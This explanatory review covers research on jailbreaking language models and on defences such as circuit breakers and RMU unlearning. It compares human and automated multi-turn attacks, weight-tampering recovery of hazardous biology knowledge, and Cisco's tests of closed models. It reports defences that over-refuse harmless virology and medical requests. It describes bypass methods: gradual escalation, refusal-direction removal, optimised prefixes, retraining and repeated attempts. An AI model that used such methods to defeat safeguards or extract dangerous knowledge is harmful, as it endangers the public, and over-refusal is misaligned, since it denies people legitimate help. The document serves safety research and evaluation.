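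The dataset has still become a standard test for detectors. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, used all 537 conversations to test a detector that uses signals inside the model to decide whether a user's messages are unsafe. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Although skilled people had written the attacks, the score was misleadingly high when the harmless conversations were unrealistic. The detector scored 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by another model, but 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from a public log of chatbot use. The cut-off that worked on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

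### What became of the defences

All four results come from 2024 tests on one small model, so they do not show how the same methods would have performed on a larger one. Developers have since built on all three published methods.

Automated attacks can now defeat circuit breakers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers usually test their defences with attacks designed for something else. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks on one defence at a time, rewarding it for getting closer to success, and gave it far more computing power than most earlier studies had used. On HarmBench, it succeeded on every request against circuit breakers, whereas the automated attacks in the Scale AI study had a combined success rate of 8.3%. The experiments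 differed in setup, but the gap is too large for that to explain, so part of the apparent human advantage in 2024 came from the weakness of the automated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues still found that people outperformed a search program in another setting, an online contest with more than 500 participants. The task was to hide instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the program succeeded in 69%. Because this result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, it is weaker evidence of what any one person could do.

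The paper by Xie and colleagues that criticised circuit breakers for producing nonsense also reported that two kinds of attack bypassed them easily. Both need more access than a chat window gives. The attacker either writes the start of the model's reply or deletes the direction in the model's internal representations that goes with refusing. Their defence, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse while that direction is deleted at random points in the network and in the text. In their tests on four families of models, it cut the success of six attacks by about 95%.

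LAT's successors also attack the model from the inside during training, but they vary the attack. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) found that LAT did better than ordinary refusal training but still left the model fairly vulnerable. The paper attributes this to LAT's use of a single disturbance in each round, which exposes the model to only one narrow way of failing at a time. Training against a small set of disturbances that produced different failures made the model considerably harder to break.

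DERTA's central idea, that a model should be able to refuse late in its answer, has held up better than DERTA itself. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a similar method, deep alignment, which also trains models on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. Models trained this way often refused 10% or more of harmless requests. The paper's alternative checks for harm at intervals while the model is writing, and it refused almost no harmless requests.

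RR, CYGNET and DERTA can all interrupt an answer that is already under way, but people still succeeded against each of them on more than half of the requests. Each reply in a gradual attack may look acceptable throughout, so a model trained to stop when its own text turns harmful may never stop, even if the conversation is heading towards harm. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found the same weakness in three newly tested open-weight models. They gave safe answers to most opening messages, but the share of safe answers fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study covered only two harmful objectives.

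Some recent defences, such as *ShallowDefend* (2026), train for conversations directly. *ShallowDefend*'s tests replay multi-turn attacks from a script that sends the same messages whatever the model replies, whereas Scale AI's testers could change course after every refusal. The paper lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

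## Human red teamers against a model trained to forget hazardous biology

The four defences in Scale AI's main test left the model's knowledge in place and were meant to keep it from coming out. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, helped develop RMU, the best-known unlearning method. On its web page for *The WMDP Benchmark*, it wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", and that even jailbreaking then fails to bring it out. Li and colleagues at Scale AI had human red teamers test a model treated with RMU, and the testers got answers to about half of the questions.

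### What WMDP-Bio measures

A public list of dangerous biology questions with their answers would itself be dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as an early step towards it or one component of it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Two more experts then judged whether it was too sensitive to publish.

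The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and later used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, at least for that model.

To score a model, a program checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability and counts that as its answer. Even a model that would refuse the question in a chat gets a score, and pure guessing earns 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, but that a low score means the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. Later research has mostly challenged the claim about low scores.

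### How RMU works

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, retrains a finished model on two kinds of text. The "forget" text consists of biology papers that the question writers drew on, and the "retain" text is ordinary Wikipedia material. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and change the weights of a second copy. They look at the internal representation of each token at one early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B. Training tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

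loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖new − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖new − old‖²

Here "new" is the representation in the copy under training and "old" is the one in the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which adds up the squared differences between two lists of numbers. The other symbols are:

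- u, a direction of length 1 that the developers draw at random before training and then keep fixed. It has no meaning.
- c, which sets how far out along u the target lies. It was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for two larger models.
- α, which sets how heavily a change on ordinary text counts. It was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B.

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token starts at (1, 2), which gives a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61. Training moves it to (5, 7), and the forget loss drops to 1² + 1² = 2. Over the same training, an ordinary token drifts from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1). The squared drift is 0.01, which is multiplied by α = 1,200 to add 12 to the loss. The total is now 14, and further training mostly undoes the drift.

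The resulting model behaves normally on ordinary text, but text that looks hazardous produces a large, meaningless signal in its early layers. The later layers cannot process that signal, so the model produces nonsense. In the first version of the method, called CUT, the developers pushed the representations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Further tests showed that the effect came from the size of the push, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one.

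Nothing in the loss refers to the facts themselves. If the bookshop from earlier sections used RMU on the last chapters of its ten detective novels, the assistant would produce gibberish whenever a customer brought them up, but it might still have the endings stored in its weights.

### What RMU achieved, and what it cost

The scores below are for three open-weight models before and after RMU. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, including virology.

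| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

Scores on WMDP-Bio fell nearly to chance, while scores on general knowledge barely changed. The last column shows that two of the models also lost essentially all of their measured knowledge of introductory virology, which medical students and public health workers need. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much. They suggest that developers could serve the unlearned model to the public and give approved researchers the original, which would require developers to verify who their customers are.

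They also tested whether the knowledge could be recovered. Probes trained on the model's internal representations did only slightly better than guessing. In a test on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the question jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. When the team retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts, its knowledge of the subject returned. They treated this as outside the threat they were addressing, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before giving users access to the model.

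### 240 hours with the unlearned model

Nathaniel Li was first author of both studies, so the Scale AI researchers were partly attacking their own defence. They applied RMU to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the base model for the other defences they tested. They rewrote a sample of 43 WMDP-Bio questions as open-ended questions, so that an attacker had to get the answer in words and could not succeed by guessing among four options.

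The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found it hard to succeed within the main test's half-hour limit, so Li and colleagues let them spend as long as they liked on any questions they chose. No two people worked on the same question. Li and colleagues ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total, an average of more than five and a half hours per question. The same six attack programs as before also tried all 43 questions.

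Human red teamers beat the best single program by 39.6 percentage points, or 17 of the 43 questions, and all six programs combined by 25.6 points, or 11 questions.

Li and colleagues give these gaps in the text of their paper and show the success rates only in a chart, but the gaps nearly determine the rates. The testers succeeded less often here than against any of the four other defences, where their lowest rate was 51.7%, so they succeeded on at most 22 questions. They must also have succeeded on at least 19, because with 18 the best program would have had only one success, and the six programs together could not have reached their combined total of seven. Of the four numbers from 19 to 22, only 22 gives a gap of exactly 39.6 after rounding.

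| Attacker | Questions answered, of 43 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 51.2% |
| Six programs combined | 11 | 25.6% |
| Best single program | 5 | 11.6% |

### How much 43 questions can show

The rates are imprecise because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 37% to 65%, so the decimals are not meaningful.

The direction of the gap is more certain. A lead of 17 questions over the best program is very unlikely to be luck, whichever questions each side answered. The lead of 11 over the six programs together is also unlikely to be luck, if people succeeded on most of the questions the programs did. If people and programs had succeeded on entirely different questions, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve, but that pattern would be odd because easy questions tend to be easy for everyone.

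The experiment therefore supports the claim that these testers did better than these programs on this model. It does not give a precise estimate of the human advantage, and it covers one model of 8 billion parameters, treated by one team. The programs ran on HarmBench's default settings, which were not designed for unlearned models, so their total of 11 is weak evidence of what a better automated attack could do. Li and colleagues also warn against comparing the human rate with the rates from the main test, because the questions, the time allowed and the grading differed.

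### The hardest target

Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. If there were 22, they account for about seven and a half of the 240 hours. Either the recorded times cover only the final attempt at each question, or the testers spent almost all of their time on attempts that failed. The tester needed more than one message in 85.7% of the successes, a slightly smaller share than in the main test.

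The testers commented that the model resisted most of their usual tactics. Two said that fictional framing, which normally works well, did not work here. The model reacted strongly to particular words, and one tester found it weaker against attacks that built up over several turns, though still more resistant than ordinary models. A tester, possibly the same one, complained that it tended to refuse harmless requests. A comment filed under circuit breakers refers to a "virology gibberish defense" and may also concern this model. Its writer had asked general questions about medicine, such as what doctors do, and found that the answer could turn into nonsense once it mentioned disease.

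*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a later study, gives a likely reason. It found that a single word from the forget text, in an otherwise harmless question, is enough to make RMU-type models misbehave. It compares such words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model malfunction when a certain input appears. RMU trains the model to fail when it recognises a certain kind of text, and one word can be enough for the model to recognise it.

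Li and colleagues suspect that attackers would need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge, but they left this for others to test. Their result therefore measures what skilled jailbreakers without biology training can do. A biologist might have asked better follow-up questions and would certainly have been better able to notice a wrong answer.

### Who checked the answers

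The team graded every submission by hand as a success or a failure because HarmBench's instructions for the usual automated judge are not suited to dual-use biology. They do not describe the graders' qualifications or their rule for accepting an answer. Each question began as a multiple-choice item with a known correct option, so a grader without biology training could have compared the model's answer with it. If the graders instead accepted any fluent reply on the right subject, some of the 22 successes may be wrong answers.

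The question matters more for RMU than for the other defences, because an attack can restore the model's fluency without restoring its knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that certain added text made an RMU model answer hazardous questions in normal sentences again, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

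A rough estimate of what the model originally knew supports the same conclusion. Untreated Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 70% on WMDP-Bio. If it guessed whenever it did not know, it knew about 60% of the answers, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. That would be about 26 of the 43 questions, and probably fewer without answer options. If so, either the testers recovered nearly everything the model had known, or the graders accepted some wrong answers. However, the 43 questions may have been easier than average for this model.

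### Removed or hidden

If human red teamers can get a model to reveal knowledge it was trained to forget, the training must have suppressed that knowledge rather than removed it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) gives a harmless example of the difference. After a single French-specific feature was switched off inside Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, the model stopped producing French but still understood it. Someone who tested only its writing would have concluded that it had forgotten the language.

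In a project lasting a few days, Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, looked for the same thing in RMU. They compared the internal representations of Zephyr-7B with those of its published RMU version on hazardous questions. The representations were similar until the eighth layer, where the RMU model's grew much larger. This growth is the random push from the forget loss, which they call "junk". They estimated its direction by subtracting one model's representations from the other's, and then prevented the RMU model from writing in that direction.

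The model became coherent again and recovered about 71% of the WMDP-Bio score it had lost, and about 45% in cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai conclude that RMU has a shallow part, which covers the knowledge with junk, and a deeper part that remains after the junk is removed. They suspect that the deeper part comes from neurons that used to process hazardous text and now write junk instead, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

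One of the WMDP researchers replied under the post that they were no longer sure RMU should count as unlearning, and that "circuit breaking" might describe it better. The developers of circuit breakers had built on RMU. Scale AI's unlearned model is therefore more similar to the defences in its main test than the term "unlearned" suggests.

Łucki and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Princeton, asked whether unlearning differs at all from ordinary safety training. They tested RMU, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Zephyr-7B. NPO trains a model away from unwanted answers. DPO is a standard method of safety training, used here to teach the model to prefer a refusal. The figures are scores on WMDP-Bio, where the untreated model got 64.4%.

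| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting the few weights that suppress the answers | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Retraining on 10 examples without the hazardous material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

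RMU was the best of the three at hiding answers from anyone reading the middle layers, as its developers had reported, but it was the easiest to undo by most other means. Retraining showed most clearly that the answers were already in the weights, because ten examples that leave out the tested knowledge cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions.

Most of these attacks need the model's weights, which a chat user does not have. The added text is a partial exception, because the researchers needed the weights to find it but it then works as ordinary input. They optimised it on six questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong, and it raised scores across the whole test.

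A score near chance can also come from the format of a model's answers, because a model that does not reply with a readable letter scores 25%, the same as guessing, whatever it knows. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) rephrased the WMDP-Bio questions for several unlearned models and found that answer format explained some of the low scores.

### Tampering as a test of what people might find

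Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that if someone with a model's weights could undo its unlearning, that is a useful warning even when the developer never publishes the weights. A tampering attack changes a model's weights or internal representations, whereas an input attack only sends text. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load of normal use, and they argue that evaluators should likewise test models under stronger attacks than they expect.

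The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, made 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct using eight methods, with eight versions of each at different stages of training. They added one published model to make 65, and attacked each with five input attacks and six tampering attacks. To rank the methods they used a score that rewards forgetting and penalises damage:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

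A perfect method would score 1. RMU scored (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84, because it cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.59. The table shows the best version of five of the methods. Its last column is a conversation test scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
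| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

RR, the training method behind circuit breakers, had the best unlearning score at 0.96 and looked almost perfect under input attacks alone, but tampering restored 40 of the 44 points it had removed. For every method that kept the model useful, at least one retraining attack restored more than 30 points, and none of these attacks used more than 16 weight updates or 128 examples. A single update restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted retraining, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

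The stronger of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack whose details the rest of the team did not know, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So a developer can use a short retraining run as a cautious estimate of what unfamiliar text attacks might achieve. All the input attacks on unlearned models used a single message, so the study does not directly measure what people can do in conversation. In a smaller experiment on nine refusal-trained models, the success of tampering correlated with the success of an automated multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Che and colleagues tested only descendants of one model and note that others may behave differently.

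Scale AI's result fits this account. The best of Che and colleagues' five input attacks raised the RMU model's score by only eight points, while their best tampering attack raised it by 31. The tampering result would have given a developer a better idea of what Scale AI's testers had already found, although the two studies used different RMU models and different forms of the questions.

### Are the recovery tests fair?

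Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model, so a rising score may reflect learning as well as recovery of hidden knowledge.

The objection is persuasive against attacks that retrain a model on biology papers, including some of Che and colleagues' strongest. It is less persuasive when the attack removes something from the model. Arditi and Chughtai removed a direction, and Łucki and colleagues deleted weights, and neither step supplies the answers to any question. The experiment with ten examples is also hard to explain as learning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that retraining on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to produce harmful output again. Their result is an intermediate case because such articles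 contain some biology but are only loosely related to the forgotten material.

Recovery also differs by unlearning method. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test like Arditi and Chughtai's on six methods. Models trained with RMU and a variant of it recovered substantially, and the NPO model regained 64% of the score it had lost. Models trained with gradient difference and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery. The knowledge may have been removed from these models, but one failed attack doesn't establish that, since Che and colleagues raised the score of their own gradient-difference model from 25% to 67% by tampering.

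Tests of unlearning have changed little. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, published in November 2026, presents a method that gets lower WMDP-Bio scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly better general knowledge. The paper still measures forgetting on WMDP-Bio by multiple-choice accuracy, a test RMU also passed in 2024.

### Never teaching the material

A developer can also leave the hazardous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. In 2025, researchers compared a model trained on ordinary data with models trained on data that had passed through a weaker or a stronger filter for dual-use biology. The filtered models matched the ordinary model's average score on four general benchmarks and scored low on a fill-in-the-blank version of WMDP-Bio.

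Filtered models differ from unlearned ones mainly in their resistance to retraining. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of text, whereas Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps to undo each unlearning method that left the model useful. The two experiments differed in models, data and the size of each step, so the ratio of more than 600 to one is only a rough guide, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The difference suggests that an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, but only has to restore knowledge that an unlearned model still holds.

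Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering cannot repair an existing model. An average over general benchmarks can also hide damage to one subject. RMU lowered Yi-34B's general knowledge score by two points overall but its virology score by nearly 35, and a filter that removes too much could cause similar damage without anyone noticing. As Li, Pan and colleagues noted, a user who can keep and retrain a model can also restore the missing knowledge, even if filtering makes that slow.

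In a chat, the main limit of filtering training data is that the model can still use information that appears in the conversation. A user who already has a technical paper can paste it in and ask for help, and a model with a search tool may find one. The model can then apply its general skill at explaining and troubleshooting to material it never saw in training. Filtering offers no protection at that point, so the developer has to rely on refusals or a classifier.

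## Automated attackers that hold conversations, 2025 to 2026

Human red teamers beat attack programs in both of Scale AI's 2024 experiments, but they could hold a conversation and try again after a refusal, while each program had to succeed with a single message. The results therefore do not show whether the testers won through skill or because they had more turns and attempts. Since 2025, researchers have tested programs that hold conversations themselves, and turns and attempts seem to account for a good part of the humans' advantage.

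### People, turns and attempts

The table below groups the results of the main 2024 test by who attacked and how. It covers the three refusal defences that Li and colleagues at Scale AI tested with both human and automated attackers, and it combines the automated attackers' results.

| | One message | A conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People | No test | 51.7% to 87.9% |
| Programs | 8.3% to 68.3% | No test |

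Li and colleagues compared opposite corners of this table, so human skill and the use of conversation changed together. Measuring the value of human skill would require comparing two cells in the same column, and measuring the value of conversation would require two in the same row. Either comparison needs data for one of the empty cells.

The number of attempts also differed. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the multi-turn conversations in Scale AI's public dataset run from 2 to 34 turns. Each turn gave the model another chance to make a mistake, and a tester could also abandon a conversation and start a new one. The programs also made many attempts while searching for an attack, but only within HarmBench's standard settings.

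Bullwinkel and colleagues have since supplied the missing result for automated multi-turn attacks on one defence, circuit breakers. Their automated Crescendo attacks had a 54.2% success rate, close to the human testers' 51.7%, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

### What repetition can do on its own

If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of producing at least one success, and 76 attempts have a 90% chance. A researcher who allowed one attempt per request would report a 3% success rate for a model that an attacker making 20 attempts could get past almost half the time.

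The calculation assumes that every request has the same 3% chance of success. Suppose the bookshop assistant instead gives away the ending of one novel in 30% of attempts and never gives away the other nine. Its average is still 3%, but after 20 attempts at each novel, the attacker almost certainly has just one of the ten endings, or 10%. A single-attempt average of 3% can therefore mean 46% or 10% after 20 attempts, and only repeated tests of each request can distinguish the two cases. Song and colleagues report success within 1, 5 and 10 trials instead of a single rate.

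The 2025 paper *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* applies this reasoning to multi-turn attacks in general and argues that much of their advantage comes from repeated attempts. Persistence helped little in the 2026 survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, but the attacker in that survey stayed in one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals remained in its context. Starting a new conversation removes those refusals and makes the next attempt closer to independent.

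### How a conversational attack program works

Zhang and colleagues, whose MT-JailBench compared five published multi-turn attacks under equal limits, divide such a program into five parts. For an attack on the bookshop assistant, these would be:

- a strategy, such as starting with the author and moving towards the plot
- a writer, usually a language model, which composes each message
- a judge, which scores each reply for how much of the ending it gives away
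- a refiner, which rewrites a message that failed
- a controller, which decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop

A published attack usually combines all five parts, including its own judge and limit on tries. If it beats a rival, the reason could be better messages, a more lenient judge or more tries. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues ran all five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests under two sets of conditions. The first used each developer's settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target per request. The second limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and did not let it start again. They then rescored the answers and counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

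The results for GPT-5 show how much these choices matter.

| Attack | Developers' settings and judge | Equal limits | Equal limits, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack led by a wide margin under its own rules but came third when all the attacks were tested under the same rules. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell only slightly with fewer attempts but dropped nearly to zero under stricter judging, so a lenient judge had accounted for most of its apparent success. Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of these attacks, rose from last to second overall and ranked first on the three older models tested.

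Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and replaced its parts one at a time with parts from the other attacks. Replacing the writer lowered the success rate substantially, while replacing the refiner or the controller made less difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's last reply, whereas the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the two did better. If so, conversation helps attackers by giving them replies to use as well as extra tries, since attackers with equal allowances got different results.

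In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared repeating one strategy with planning a new one for each run. They ran Crescendo's writer several times on each request with a fixed strategy, so the conversations differed only by chance, and ran X-Teaming's writer with a newly planned strategy each time. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's took longer to reach about the same level. They also combined Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's refiner and controller, and the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

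All five attacks hold conversations, so MT-JailBench cannot show how a single-message attacker would have done with the same ten exchanges. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a different setting. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one AI agent to get another to do things that its safeguards forbid. On the hardest tasks, success rates peaked at 73.1% for a version of the attacker with a single message and a larger allowance of text, and at 77.4% for a version with up to three turns. Both versions settled on messages of about 70 tokens, and the researchers concluded that this attacker did not depend on planning across turns.

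That is the clearest evidence here that the number of turns can matter little when the attacker is the same, but it has limits. Three turns leave little room for gradual escalation, the rates are the highest reached during training, and the Operator's safeguards restrict actions rather than access to knowledge. The attacker was also trained over many tries, so it had already used repetition to find a single message that works.

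### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

Attack researchers had mostly tested open-weight models or a few commercial ones. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, compares single prompts with conversations on 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It reports 2,006 single prompts per model, 30,090 in all, and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could change course after each reply. Given their number, the attacks were presumably mostly automated.

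Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column uses the repetition formula to give the number of independent single-prompt tries needed to match the multi-turn success rate.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5 |
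| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | none |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | none |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | none |

An attacker who sends several messages gets several tries, and this repetition could in principle account for every rise in the table. GPT-5.4's rate grew ninefold, about the increase that ten independent tries at 2.74% would produce. This doesn't establish that repetition was the cause, and the number of tries is only a rough measure because Cisco's prompts surely varied in difficulty.

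Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. Repetition cannot explain this, since extra tries can only raise a success rate. The most likely reason is that Cisco used different attacks in the two tests. Its single prompts deliberately included some with high success rates, and the Nova models may have been especially weak against those. Whatever the reason, the difference between the two columns mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of changing the test.

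Comparisons down a column are more reliable because the models faced the same kinds of attack. On single prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by about half a percentage point, and most buyers would treat them as equally safe. In conversation, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 more than twice as often as against Claude Opus 4.5. By Cisco's method, a rate of 25% on the roughly 466 attacks each model faced has a margin of about four points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano did better than the full GPT-5.4, at 12.18% and 12.61%.

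The most controlled comparison involves Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI offers with or without a reasoning mode. In this mode, the model works through a problem before replying. With the attacks unchanged, turning the mode on cut the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points and the single-prompt rate by about ten. Conley and Chang do not explain why. They recommend that developers document how such settings affect safety, because a company building on a model may choose a setting for speed without knowing that it changes what the model refuses.

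The choice of strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Cisco sorted its attacks into five families, which Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes as role-playing, misdirection, splitting a request into parts, reframing after a refusal, and gradual escalation. Averaged over all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for escalation to 29.89% for role-playing. Within each family, the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points.

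### How far Cisco's numbers reach

Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters, background instructions and other software that surround them in a finished product, so the attack success rates do not describe what a user of ChatGPT or Gemini would experience. A chat service with a good filter might stop many of the successful attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that results for closed models may also reflect safeguards that the developer runs behind the programming interface, such as GPT-5's safety classifiers.

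The scoring also relies on labels that Cisco's own earlier process attached to each answer. Conley and Chang did not recheck them, and they ask readers not to take the rates as absolute measures of harm. This caveat is important because stricter judging in MT-JailBench cut one attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 65.4% to 7.6%, and readers of Cisco's results have no similar check.

Cisco also sells protection against these attacks. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) promotes a product that includes automated red-teaming, and Chang also co-wrote the study. The study recommends that companies commission independent multi-turn tests before deploying a model if their supplier doesn't disclose multi-turn results. The advice is reasonable, but Cisco offers this service. Its commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it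 is a reason for another laboratory to repeat them.

Cisco also claimed, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn results was larger for developers whose public statements stress the power of their models than for those that stress safety. This claim needs more caution than the rates themselves. The 15 models come from only five companies, too few to support a general rule about corporate priorities, and the Nova results show that the gap depends heavily on which prompts the tester picks.

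The same two researchers had reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were between two and ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single prompts. They see the same pattern in the new results for closed models, and it holds for most of the 15, though not for Amazon's.

### The 88% headline and the biology test

In July 2026, Cisco's work reached a much wider audience as a story about biological weapons. The Next Web's headline, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, also included an attack success rate of 88%. A reader would conclude that Cisco got biological weapons information from some model in 88% of its attempts.

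The 88% from the May study is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, across all topics, which range from brand names to murder. Conley and Chang give no rate for biology in their text. They also warn against reading much into any single category, since most combinations of model and category were tested with five attacks. With five attacks, one more success moves the rate by 20 points.

Cisco did test biology, but the published account of that test is much less detailed. According to The Next Web, which cites a Wall Street Journal report, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually, and obtained information about biological weapons. Grok, the source of the 88% figure, is not among the three. The article does not give the number of attempts, so a success rate for biology cannot be calculated from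 it. It also does not specify whether the researchers used the public chat products with their filters or the underlying models.

The article also includes no assessment of the answers Cisco obtained. The biology and terrorism experts it mentions, who found some chatbot answers dangerously accurate, were examining ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT. Cisco's test shows that a short conversation could get past the refusals of three leading systems on this subject at least once. It is unknown whether the answers were correct or more useful than a textbook. Chang's summary was that no model can be completely protected from a user who persists long enough, which is a claim more about the number of attempts than the number of turns.

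### Whether people still lead

Groups of people still find attacks that a single run of an automated attacker misses. There is little evidence that individuals outperform automated attackers, and the average participant appears to do worse.

The hidden-instruction contest that Nasr and colleagues ran offers the fairest comparison between people and programs, because each attempt by either is a single planted text. This removes the difference in turns, so the contest is a better test of human skill than Scale AI's experiment, though it concerns hijacked assistants, not biology.

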